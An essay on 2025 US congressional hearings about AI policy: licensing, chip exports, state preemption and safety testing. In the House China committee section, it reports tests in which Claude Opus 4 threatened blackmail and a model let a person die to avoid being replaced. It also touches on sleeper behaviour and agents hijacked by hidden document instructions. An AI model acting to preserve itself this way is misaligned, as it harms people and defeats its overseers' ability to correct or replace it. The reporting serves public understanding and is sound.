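Next Cruz accused Biden of trying to copy Europe. He said Biden's executive order had portrayed AI as dangerous, prepared the way for audits and risk assessments, and inspired state legislatures to propose costly rules of their own. He also criticized milder measures, comparing some colleagues' calls for government guidance on best practice to something out of Orwell. He complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Two of the witnesses, Altman and Smith, had asked for licensing in 2023. Cruz said America could not let regulation, "even the supposedly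 benign kind", choke innovation.

Cruz promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. He said it would remove barriers to AI adoption, prevent needless state regulation and help the supply chain grow, but he gave no details. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, under which companies could apply to the White House science office for temporary waivers of federal regulations. Altman's 2023 licensing plan would instead have required developers to get the government's permission before releasing a powerful model.

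### Cantwell: winning with standards and public research

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted the goal. "I am all for winning," she said, citing as proof the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which supports domestic chipmaking and research. She wanted continued investment in the National Science Foundation and regretted that seven bills the committee approved the year before had stalled. One, which she wrote with the Indiana Republican Todd Young, concerned standards at NIST.

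Other Democrats made similar arguments for public spending. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois asked whether Elon Musk's cost-cutting team would have spared the project that created the internet. Cruz had credited the internet boom to deregulation, and she was reminding him that the government had paid for the early research. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said Trump's cuts to basic research would destroy the nation's competitive advantage. Smith largely agreed with them about research. He said officials around the world had studied the American system of national laboratories and universities, and he worried Americans took it for granted.

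Cantwell then asked each witness for a yes or no on whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Cantwell's record of the exchange from the Senate Commerce Committee, uses words in square brackets to change the question to whether NIST should support the development of standards. Smith had pointed out at the hearing that industry groups often create standards that NIST later adopts, and Cantwell had quickly agreed.

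Cantwell's examples were the protocols that let computers exchange web pages, and she called what she wanted "code for code". Such standards help products work together, but they do not help a company decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Cruz later said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, which suggests that he was thinking of risk assessments while Cantwell was talking about protocols. NIST does both kinds of work, so both senators had a point.

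Young argued for standards entirely on the grounds of international competition. He suggested that if the United States adopted none, other countries would write theirs without consulting it. Smith said this had already happened with privacy. Europe passed privacy laws, Congress did not, and most American companies of any size now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. Smith said the country could not influence the rest of the world "if you do nothing".

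### The chip diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, just before it left office. The rule covered exports of advanced chips and model weights and sorted countries into tiers. The second tier, about 120 countries by Smith's count, included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. These countries could buy American AI chips only up to a cap. Biden's officials wanted to keep the largest data centres in the United States and the countries it trusted most, and to make it harder for chips to reach China through other countries.

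Cruz said the AI diffusion rule would have crippled American sales and handed important markets to China. He and Cantwell had jointly urged Biden not to adopt it, and he was pleased that Trump had confirmed plans to rescind it. The Commerce Department announced the rescission five days after the hearing. Cantwell also wanted to sell American chips widely, but only to buyers that would prevent diversion to China, let the United States verify this, and open their markets to American cloud companies. She warned that export controls were "not a trade strategy" for the president to use in negotiations.

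All four witnesses welcomed the end of the chip export rule, but none wanted to drop all restrictions. Cruz mentioned Nvidia's view that American chips should go everywhere, even to China, and asked what should replace the rule. Altman wanted the United States to lead the spread of AI rather than stop it. He said companies should train their models and build their biggest data centres in the United States, and build others abroad to run the finished models. Su asked for simple rules. Intrator put national security first and complained that the industry had had too little say.

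Smith gave the most detailed answer. He would scrap the caps but let advanced chips go only to secure data centres run by trusted companies, with controls to keep out the Chinese military. His plan for selling more chips abroad would also prohibit certain uses of AI models, such as creating "the next pandemic, a biological weapon, a nuclear weapon". This was the plainest reference to AI causing mass death in a hearing that lasted more than three hours.

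The companies had a lot to gain. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries, and OpenAI had just begun offering to help foreign governments build data centres. They mainly argued that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. The strength of that argument depended on how many chips China could spare, which nobody estimated. Smith wrote in his testimony that China was offering developing countries subsidised access to chips that were "scarce".

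The argument also depended on what counted as winning the race. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. He pointed out that 78 per cent of people live outside both the United States and China, and that the Chinese company Huawei had become hard to dislodge from phone networks once established. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether this was the right way to see the race, Altman said he wanted the whole world using American chips, models and applications. Schmidt had told House members a month earlier that the race was to reach superintelligence. If the race is for customers instead, a country can win without building the most dangerous system first, and safety helps it sell its technology. Smith said countries would use American AI only if they trusted it.

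### Altman on government approval

The sharpest contrast with 2023 came after Cruz mentioned SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created the equivalent of a motor vehicle office for registering AI. California's legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would mainly have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Cruz then asked how much it would harm America's chances of winning the race to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

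"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, but most of the rest of his answer was about other things. He said AI companies needed computing power, algorithms and data, and that their efforts could fail if rules on training data were stricter than those abroad or if the country could not build data centres and chips. He came closest to addressing the question when he said people would choose a foreign product if something prevented American companies from making the best one. He was also nervous about setting standards too early, though he was content for a government body to adopt them after the industry had worked them out.

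Altman may have been answering a different question from the one he had addressed in 2023. Cruz's question described the process as "heavy handed", and few witnesses would defend a process described that way. Altman's 2023 plan had applied only to the most capable models. The comparison with Europe is also misleading, because the EU's AI Act does not require government approval before release and is less strict on this point than Altman's plan was. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to test the most powerful, but these duties did not apply until August 2025.

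Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that the company often had to leave the EU out of product launches because of the "long process before a model can go out". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blamed Europe's privacy law for limiting access to the best models.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he did not think anyone, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not. He thought some policy was good but could easily go too far, and he said experience had made him more worried about the consequences if it did.

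Altman still wanted some regulation. He had told Klobuchar, whose bill would put guardrails on the riskiest uses of AI, that regulating AI according to risk made sense. He later told Lummis that he wanted one light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. Agreeing with Klobuchar brought him close to the position of Christina Montgomery of IBM, the only witness to oppose a new agency in May 2023.

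Altman had, however, reversed his position on government permission. He had volunteered the idea of licensing in 2023, but two years later he did not suggest it even for the most capable models. He had already been concerned in 2023 about going too far, saying that licensing might let China overtake American companies, and he now gave that concern much more weight. The only reason he offered for the change was the experience he mentioned to Schatz.

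Altman's forecast for AGI makes that reason seem weak. In 2023 he told Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached AGI. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, licensing had become more urgent. The statement has only a short passage on safety, which says that AGI will not reach its full potential unless it is safe and that OpenAI therefore tests its models relentlessly.

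Most of Altman's statement is about the benefits of AI and the infrastructure it needs. He said a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if one step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing, the next equal step takes ten times as much again. He thought the expense was worthwhile because the value to society of each step grew even faster, but he offered no evidence for that.

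The forecast was not spoken at the hearing. Altman said Cruz's opening had inspired him to depart from his script, and he told a story about learning to program in an attic in St Louis. No senator asked him aloud when AGI would arrive. Nobody quoted his licensing proposal to him, although Klobuchar had questioned him at the 2023 hearing.

### Smith on "pre-release reviews"

Smith's position was less clear. In September 2023 he had wanted an independent agency to license the release of the most advanced models. When Cruz asked about prior approval in 2025, Smith agreed with Altman and said the country must be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. But in the last answer of the hearing, on whether to stop states from regulating AI, he said it would help the industry if the federal government could lead on product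 safety and "pre-release reviews".

These statements are compatible if government specialists could test a model and tell the company what they found, but could not stop its release. Smith would then have given up the essential feature of a licence, the government's power to refuse it. Alternatively, he may have objected mainly to separate approvals in 50 states, in which case he had conceded very little. Cruz closed the hearing straight afterwards, so nobody asked Smith which he meant.

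His written answers suggest that he favoured reviews of models without a veto. He supported the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tested models with their developers, and noted that it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also favoured "risk-based guardrails" and voluntary cybersecurity standards, but did not propose licensing models.

### Were they right about approval?

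The best argument for the witnesses' position is that nobody knew which tests a model should have to pass. Smith said in his written answers that even companies lacked agreed ways to identify the most likely risks and test for them. A regulator without good tests would have to reject models arbitrarily or approve them all. Amodei had raised a similar worry about fixed tests in July 2023.

An American approval requirement also could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its models. Smith told Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, that Microsoft had banned its employees from using the DeepSeek app because of propaganda and data going to China, but had been able to alter the published model to remove harmful effects. If American companies had to wait for approval while foreign developers did not, customers might end up with the less carefully tested product.

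How much of its lead America would lose to a delay depends on the delay's length, which none of the witnesses discussed. Altman said the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Schmitt put it at perhaps two to six months for language models, and Lummis at about six. A two-week review would use up a small part of a six-month lead, while a year-long one would use up all of it. "Disastrous" fairly describes the year-long review, but not obviously the short one.

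Altman told Schatz that some policy was good because airline passengers want to trust a plane without testing its safety themselves. His example unintentionally supported the case for licensing, because passengers can trust planes partly because the government certifies aircraft before airlines fly them. Smith had used the same certification process in 2023 to explain his proposed licence.

The companies' own checks were weaker than they sounded. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how Microsoft tested its Copilot assistant, and Smith described a Deployment Safety Board on which Microsoft and OpenAI decided together whether a model was safe to release. By Toner's account, Microsoft had bypassed this board in India, but Hickenlooper did not ask about that.

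Mistakes can also be hard to undo, which was why Turk had wanted checks before release. The point applied to OpenAI's plans, since Altman told Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that the company would release an open-source model that summer and hoped it would be the leading one.

The shortage of good tests was a serious objection to licensing in 2025, but also a reason to develop better tests quickly. Cruz's hostility to testing regimes and government guidance would have made that harder. Altman and Smith both supported more work on testing at NIST, so on this question they were closer to Cantwell than to Cruz.

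Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was Altman's most direct critic at the hearing. He quoted Altman's recent view that the government should not impose privacy rules on AI but should "respond very quickly as the problems emerge". Markey said there was no need to wait, since biased algorithms were already making it harder for Black and Latino families to get mortgages and for people with disabilities to get jobs. Altman and Smith agreed that algorithms could discriminate, and said their companies worked to prevent it.

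A more suspicious reading is that the companies had persuaded Congress that light regulation was patriotic. Leach made a similar argument about the earlier Judiciary hearings. But on 8 May the chair presented light regulation as patriotic before any witness had spoken. The transcript cannot show who had persuaded whom beforehand. Budd, Rosen and Gary Peters of Michigan all mentioned earlier conversations with Altman, and Rosen had spoken to him the previous day.

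### Children, jobs and the singularity

Senators from both parties raised harms, but seldom catastrophic ones. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "Not particularly," Altman said. Moreno did not want to overregulate, but he said the country could not repeat the mistakes of social media. His view of social media's history was closer to Blumenthal's than to Cruz's. Altman volunteered that people were relying on AI for life advice and emotional support, and that this needed careful watching.

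Klobuchar spoke about people who distribute or fake sexual images of teenagers, and linked the practice to more than 20 suicides in a year. She and Cruz had worked together on the Take It Down Act, a bill against such images that had passed both chambers and was on its way to Trump. Cruz was evidently willing to regulate a specific harmful use of AI.

Peters asked about jobs, saying Altman had told him the year before that AI could eliminate upwards of 70 per cent of them. Altman did not dispute the figure. He said that technology had always changed work but might do so much faster this time, and that the best thing OpenAI could do was give people its tools early so that society could adapt. This is also an argument against long reviews before release, though Altman had not used it with Cruz. The argument is stronger for job losses, to which people can adjust, than for a pandemic.

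Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders could help check a company's own tests. Altman said outside testers were already critical to OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. He had also wanted independent audits in 2023, but as part of a system in which the government could revoke a licence.

Loss of control came up as a joke and then as a question that nobody pursued. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, referred to the Terminator films, in which an AI tries to wipe out humanity, and said he slept better knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". He then asked for five words on what would help them win the race, and Smith's first answer was "More electricians".

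Near the end, John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told Altman that some people were worried about AI and asked him to address the singularity, the idea that AI will start improving itself and change the world faster than people can follow. Altman said he was excited but cautious and felt small next to it. He said AI tools would begin helping to create their successors and that people had to approach this with "humility and some caution". Fetterman compared the witnesses to Edison rather than asking whether people could lose control of such systems.

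### The written questions

Senators asked more about risk in their written questions. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who had not attended, reminded Altman of his prediction that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it was superhuman in general. Wicker asked what should be done to prevent this and whether to ban it. Altman replied that OpenAI's models had robust guardrails and no agenda of their own, but he did not say whether he favoured a ban.

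Schatz sent Altman 20 numbered questions. He asked whether OpenAI's board was responsible for ensuring models were thoroughly tested before release, and whether employees should feel free to raise concerns about national security. Altman said that a board committee oversaw safety and major releases, and that staff could raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Schatz also cited Altman's 2023 testimony, but only his remarks on OpenAI's corporate structure.

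Some of Altman's written replies about safety were more revealing than his spoken testimony. When asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under Biden, he wrote only that the company continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent AI. When asked about the safety commitments companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, he said OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them.

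Cantwell asked Altman and Smith whether they supported the AI Safety Institute. Altman called it a good model for voluntary partnership. Rosen wrote that the country lacked the standards and trained workforce to tell whether it could trust what AI models produced, and asked how Congress could help. But risk was a minority interest in the written questions, as it was in the hearing. Markey sent OpenAI 13 questions, about half of them on the environmental effects of data centres, and other senators asked about research cuts, tariffs, fusion power and Wi-Fi.

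In their written questions, no senator asked what would happen if people could no longer control an AI system. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, came closest when she asked Smith how to protect AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, from cyberattacks. Smith warned that one compromised agent could cause a chain of failures in others, and that such systems often work without direct human oversight. In his examples, the problem started with a human attacker who, for example, hacked a warehouse robot or hid instructions in a document that an agent would read.

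## How risk witnesses recast their warnings: the China committee hearing of June 2025

Seven weeks after the Senate Commerce hearing, two witnesses told the House Select Committee on China that people might lose control of advanced AI. They were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, and Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The committee had announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that members would use the hearing, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

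John Moolenaar, the Republican chair, opened the hearing on 25 June 2025 by saying that the country was in a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. He soon added that no company, American or Chinese, should release AI until people know it is safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Like his remarks, much of the hearing moved back and forth between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of losing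 to China.

### Beall's two races

Beall had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of frontier models. He argued that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial dominance, by which he also meant military and geopolitical advantage. He called it the ancient game of great-power politics "played with new pieces". The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He said a superintelligent system without guardrails could destroy electrical grids, develop incurable viruses or empty every bank account in the world.

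For the race with China, Beall wanted Congress to keep American technology out of Chinese hands. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before. He backed a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud services. He also wanted American companies to move faster, with deregulation, more sales abroad and quick adoption of AI by the armed forces, which he hoped could become twice as lethal at half the cost.

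On superintelligence, he first wanted a classified government programme to measure the risks that people would lose control of advanced models or that someone would turn them into weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China about precautions, provided the two sides could find ways to verify them. He stressed that the United States would keep competing with China in everything else.

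Beall was blunter in writing than in speech. In his prepared text, he warned of an existential crisis, suggested that the United States and China might need a treaty, and compared the superintelligence race to the Cuban missile crisis, something nobody could win but people might survive. At the hearing, he spoke only of a crisis and left out the treaty and the line about survival.

He distinguished between two things that people call winning, but he didn't explain how the country could compete as hard as possible in one race and hold back in the other. The companies competing with China for customers are also trying to build superintelligence, with the same chips and staff. Deregulation would probably speed up both efforts. The government could learn from a testing programme how close the danger was, but testing alone would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

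### Clark's testimony

Clark told the committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI but that winning would not be enough, because "we have to get safety right". He used "powerful AI" to mean something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thought companies might be able to build it by late 2026 or early 2027. He had made the same argument that morning in Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), where he also said that China's many new nuclear plants put it in a strong position to power AI.

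He described two kinds of danger. People could misuse AI, since a model that improves at science also improves at the dangerous parts of it. AI systems could also do things their makers did not intend. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

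He then applied the experiment to China, saying that America could manage such behaviour at home but not there. The evidence he submitted was more mixed. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) reports that Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which refused to answer four of them. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The DeepSeek model was more willing to help, but it was much less capable on most tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, where it scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80.

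Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that American models such as Claude consistently refused these requests. Clark's reply in *Questions for the Record* (2025) gave Claude's figures but did not point out that they contradicted her claim.

Clark mainly asked for stronger export controls on advanced chips, because the competition "fundamentally runs on compute". He also wanted Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test models for national security risks and for behaviour like the attempted blackmail. Finally, he wanted federal agencies, especially the intelligence services, to adopt AI faster.

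### What members asked

Fourteen members questioned the witnesses. By a rough count, four of the fourteen, two from each party, asked about AI systems acting against people's wishes. Krishnamoorthi described another Anthropic experiment, in which a model called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced, and asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark said that researchers put models in extreme situations to study them, and answered yes when pressed.

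Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies did this research and published it. Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for such hidden behaviour. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He had some reason to remain worried, since publishing a flaw does not fix it and Clark mentioned nothing that obliged companies to keep publishing.

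Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. Clark said nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tried to blackmail people. Beall said developers grow AI systems rather than build them, and don't understand in detail how they work. In his view, the danger would start when a system could build its own successors.

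Moran had asked what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall's answer applied to any country, and Clark's written statement suggested that American companies were closer to the line. Anthropic had tested how much AI models could speed up the training of another model. DeepSeek's updated R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 per cent for an experienced human engineer. No member mentioned these figures. Moran agreed with Beall about the line and then said the country had to win the race.

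Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the most direct question about loss of control. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether any country's mistake, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and asked for written answers. In the written answers he submitted on 10 September, Clark responded to Stevens and to Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, but not to Tokuda.

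Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad, and went on to suggest that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed. Like Matheny in June 2023, he argued that safety would help American companies sell their products, and he said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off. Johnson said he wanted to believe it and turned to Mahnken, who thought too much concern for safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

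Clark was less confident about the trade-off when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside checks. Clark said the question showed the challenge of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought it was too early to require such checks because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

### What Anthropic had asked for in 2023

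Two years earlier, Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to make tests compulsory even though nobody had yet worked out what they should be. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023) said more explicitly than his speech to the senators that strict standards might substantially slow AI development. Amodei thought this "may be a necessary outcome", although he hoped companies would compete to meet the standards.

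| Subject | Amodei, July 2023 | Clark, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Secure the supply chain and keep the technology from bad actors | Strengthen export controls on chips and restrict exports of some model weights |
| Tests before release | Compulsory, with release only for models that pass | More government capacity to test; too early to decide on compulsory checks |
| Speed | A substantial slowdown might be necessary | No trade-off with safety so far |
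| Security at AI companies | Strict cybersecurity standards that developers must meet | A federal framework that would strengthen security, without details |
| Loss of control | A long-term risk, at the extreme a threat to humanity | A risk already visible in experiments, which the government should test for |
| Government use of AI | Not among his requests | Rapid adoption, especially by intelligence agencies |
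| Electricity | Not among his requests | 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027 |

Anthropic was still concerned about chips, supported testing and preferred NIST as the agency to oversee it. It added electricity and government adoption to its priorities, both of which would also help the company grow or bring it business. Clark noted that all 18 US intelligence agencies were using versions of Claude built for national security work.

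The most important thing missing in 2025 was the power to stop a release. Under questioning at the 2023 hearing, Amodei described tests before release as a form of "prior restraint", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, and wanted a way to recall models if the tests proved wrong. By 2025 government specialists tested Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement, but Clark noted in his written statement that the company still decided whether and when to release them.

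The comparison has limits because Clark was speaking to a committee on China, and Amodei to one that was considering licences. But Khanna and Stevens both gave Clark a clear opportunity to ask for compulsory checks. Stevens asked in writing whether Congress should consider guardrails or licensing for open models that raise national security risks. Clark replied that the government should be able to test all frontier models, but he did not say whether developers should need a licence.

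However, Clark was in one way bolder than Amodei about loss of control. In 2023 Amodei wrote that the risk was too abstract and distant to address easily through policy, and that it might be best to start with more imminent dangers. Clark described a specific experiment to 14 members of Congress and asked for federal tests for the behaviour it had revealed.

### How the warnings changed

Beall presented loss of control as a threat to national security. He put it alongside weapons in a classified testing programme, and he thanked Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse". He also warned Moulton that AI could upset the strategic balance by inventing new missiles or missile defences. Members who deal with foreign threats every day can readily understand this framing, but it encourages them to look for an enemy, when a system could escape its American makers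 with no enemy involved. Russell's 2023 explanation of the problem, a machine that pursues the wrong objective very effectively, did not involve a foreign government.

Clark focused mainly on measures that people worried about China and people worried about catastrophe could both support. Export controls make it harder for China to catch up and for companies like DeepSeek to build powerful models with few safeguards. Better laboratory security helps prevent theft, which would help a rival and put a model beyond its maker's safeguards. William Saunders had warned senators about this danger in September 2024. Clark told Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, that as the technology became more sensitive, companies should develop the most powerful systems in the United States under its full protection.

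Clark made this argument against the Trump administration too, so it was not just a way of pleasing Republicans. After the administration decided in July to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, his written answers called the decision very concerning and said it would surrender America's most critical advantage. Mahnken supported export controls but gave a better reason to be cautious about them. He said they had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people understood it, and he expected China to get better at making its own chips. If he was right, controls could delay China but not stop it. Clark still wanted the time that Amodei had asked for in 2023, but he no longer wanted the compulsory standards that the extra time was meant to allow.

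Clark also proposed testing and transparency instead of licences. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that Congress needed a federal framework, which could be based on transparency and on making AI companies safer and more secure. Under such rules, the government would learn about a dangerous model but could not block its release. Clark and Beall both presented federal rules as protection against worse ones, since an accident in an unregulated industry could lead Congress to overreact, as Beall thought had happened with nuclear power. But Clark told Moulton that without a federal framework, the country should keep the option of acting through the states.

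Beall's proposal for talks with China was politically the riskiest, and he gave assurances that he was not being soft on China, saying, "I am not suggesting we send the Facebook friend requests." Moulton went further, calling for something like a Geneva Convention to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken replied that such an agreement was very far off because nobody knew how AI would develop. In 2023 Bengio had wanted to start agreeing safety rules with China straight away, whereas Beall would wait until uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, when it might be too late to work out how to verify an agreement. Beall seemed aware of this difficulty, telling Moulton that people dealing with exponential change always act either too early or too late.

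### Did the witnesses concede too much?

Some people who shared the witnesses' fears disliked how they were presented. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praised Beall's division into two races but thought everyone would lose the race to superintelligence by default, even if America got there first. If so, a witness who promises that America can win drops the most important part of the warning.

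thezvi also found a problem with Mahnken's claim that China was a "fast follower", which copies other countries' inventions and improves on them. If that is true, every American acceleration sets a faster pace for China to copy, and Americans then treat China's progress as a reason to accelerate again. Talk of a race could feed the race in this way.

thezvi also complained that Clark had understated what Anthropic believed. He thought Clark repeatedly held back when members gave him a chance to explain how serious the situation was, and that he should have simply answered yes to Khanna. When members asked about jobs, Clark recommended collecting more data, although Amodei had predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, about the May hearing, criticized Altman more harshly for acting as if AI posed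 no major risks. That criticism would be unfair to Clark, who had told Congress about a model attempting blackmail.

The transcript partly supports the complaint about understatement. Clark told Johnson that there was no trade-off between safety and speed, then told Khanna that the country had to weigh one against the other. He expected transformative technology by the end of 2026, but told Tokuda that the conversation about its wider effects on society was one to be ready for in "3 or 4 years or so". These answers are hard to reconcile, but they don't prove that he was hiding his real views. He may have changed his mind about compulsory tests or answered badly under time pressure.

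Clark also had a reason to be careful, because if he had begun with extinction, he might have spent more of the morning on questions like Hinson's. She noted that members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark answered that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

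The case for the witnesses is that they reached people who would not otherwise have listened. Shakeel Hashim's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published in Transformer, argued that members had shown an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before. Hashim thought the mood was more practical than in spring 2023 and more likely to last, though he admitted that this might be wishful thinking. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That seems too strong, because the Senate hearing of July 2023 was at least as serious about catastrophe and did not approach it through China.

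The witnesses also probably changed few minds that morning. Krishnamoorthi had his film clip and his bill ready before any of them spoke, and he mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark. Dunn greeted Clark as someone he already knew. The approach is more likely to have reached Moran, who said that government should get out of innovators' way and then agreed that it had to test systems capable of building their successors. But he arrived with a well-informed question about automated research, so someone may have briefed him beforehand. Moolenaar, who controlled the committee's agenda, asked about chips, the Cold War and immigration.

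Several members also treated the warning as a reason to race. Beall had described superintelligence as a race against time, but Torres then said that the first country to build it would probably be the superpower of the century. He wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. The Fox Business article *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Beall and Clark on the danger of overregulation but mentioned neither the blackmail experiment nor the possibility of people losing control of AI.

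The witnesses' defenders can point to some later evidence. Carrier Management (2026) reported that in April 2026 Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who had not been at the June hearing, asked a panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" in the AI race. The witnesses' approach may have helped make that an acceptable question for a Republican. A simpler explanation is that an AI developer was then restricting a new model to selected customers because it seemed able to hack banks and government agencies. Beall spoke at the same event and, according to SecurityWeek, warned lawmakers that the country could lose its competitive edge.

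## July 2025 to December 2026: state laws, chatbots and the return of loss of control

Cruz ended the Senate Commerce hearing of 8 May 2025 by asking about a ten-year "learning period" for AI. Within a week, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of it as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

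### The fight over state laws

On 21 May, a week after that vote, a subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership". Two of the four witnesses, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, supported a moratorium. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, said he preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was the only opponent, and said the industry had already "fooled us once".

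In Hendrix's transcript, the supporters' main argument is about cost. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions and means of enforcement. He said a large company could afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules but a start-up could not. The chair, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, added that older consumer protection laws already covered AI and that China was "close on our heels".

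The argument about China was the weaker of the two, because the state laws at stake have little effect on how fast a laboratory can train its next model, though they may be a nuisance to businesses. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, listed the kinds of law in a statement. Some make companies disclose that they are using AI, some deal with deepfakes in elections, and others protect people when an algorithm helps decide whether they get health care, housing or a job.

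Pallone also objected that Republicans had no national law ready to replace the state ones. A bipartisan House task force had advised Congress to study preemption and to define precisely which state laws it would override, if any, but the moratorium covered any AI or automated decision-making system. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the right length for a moratorium was "zero time".

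Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the DeepSeek hearing, said nobody wanted the ban to last ten years. He hoped Congress would pass a national law within months, and he saw the ban as a way to get everyone to negotiate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed with Republicans that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she expected the ban to make Congress less likely to act. Her argument was stronger, because companies that disliked regulation would get what they wanted on the first day and then have little reason to bargain. As an example, Trahan cited a bipartisan privacy bill that she said Republican leaders had killed as soon as technology companies lobbied against it.

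The opening statements were about consumers, children and start-ups, and none mentioned people losing control of AI. But the moratorium mattered a great deal to people worried about catastrophe, because states were the most likely to pass a law on the subject. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A ten-year ban on enforcement would probably have made that law useless.

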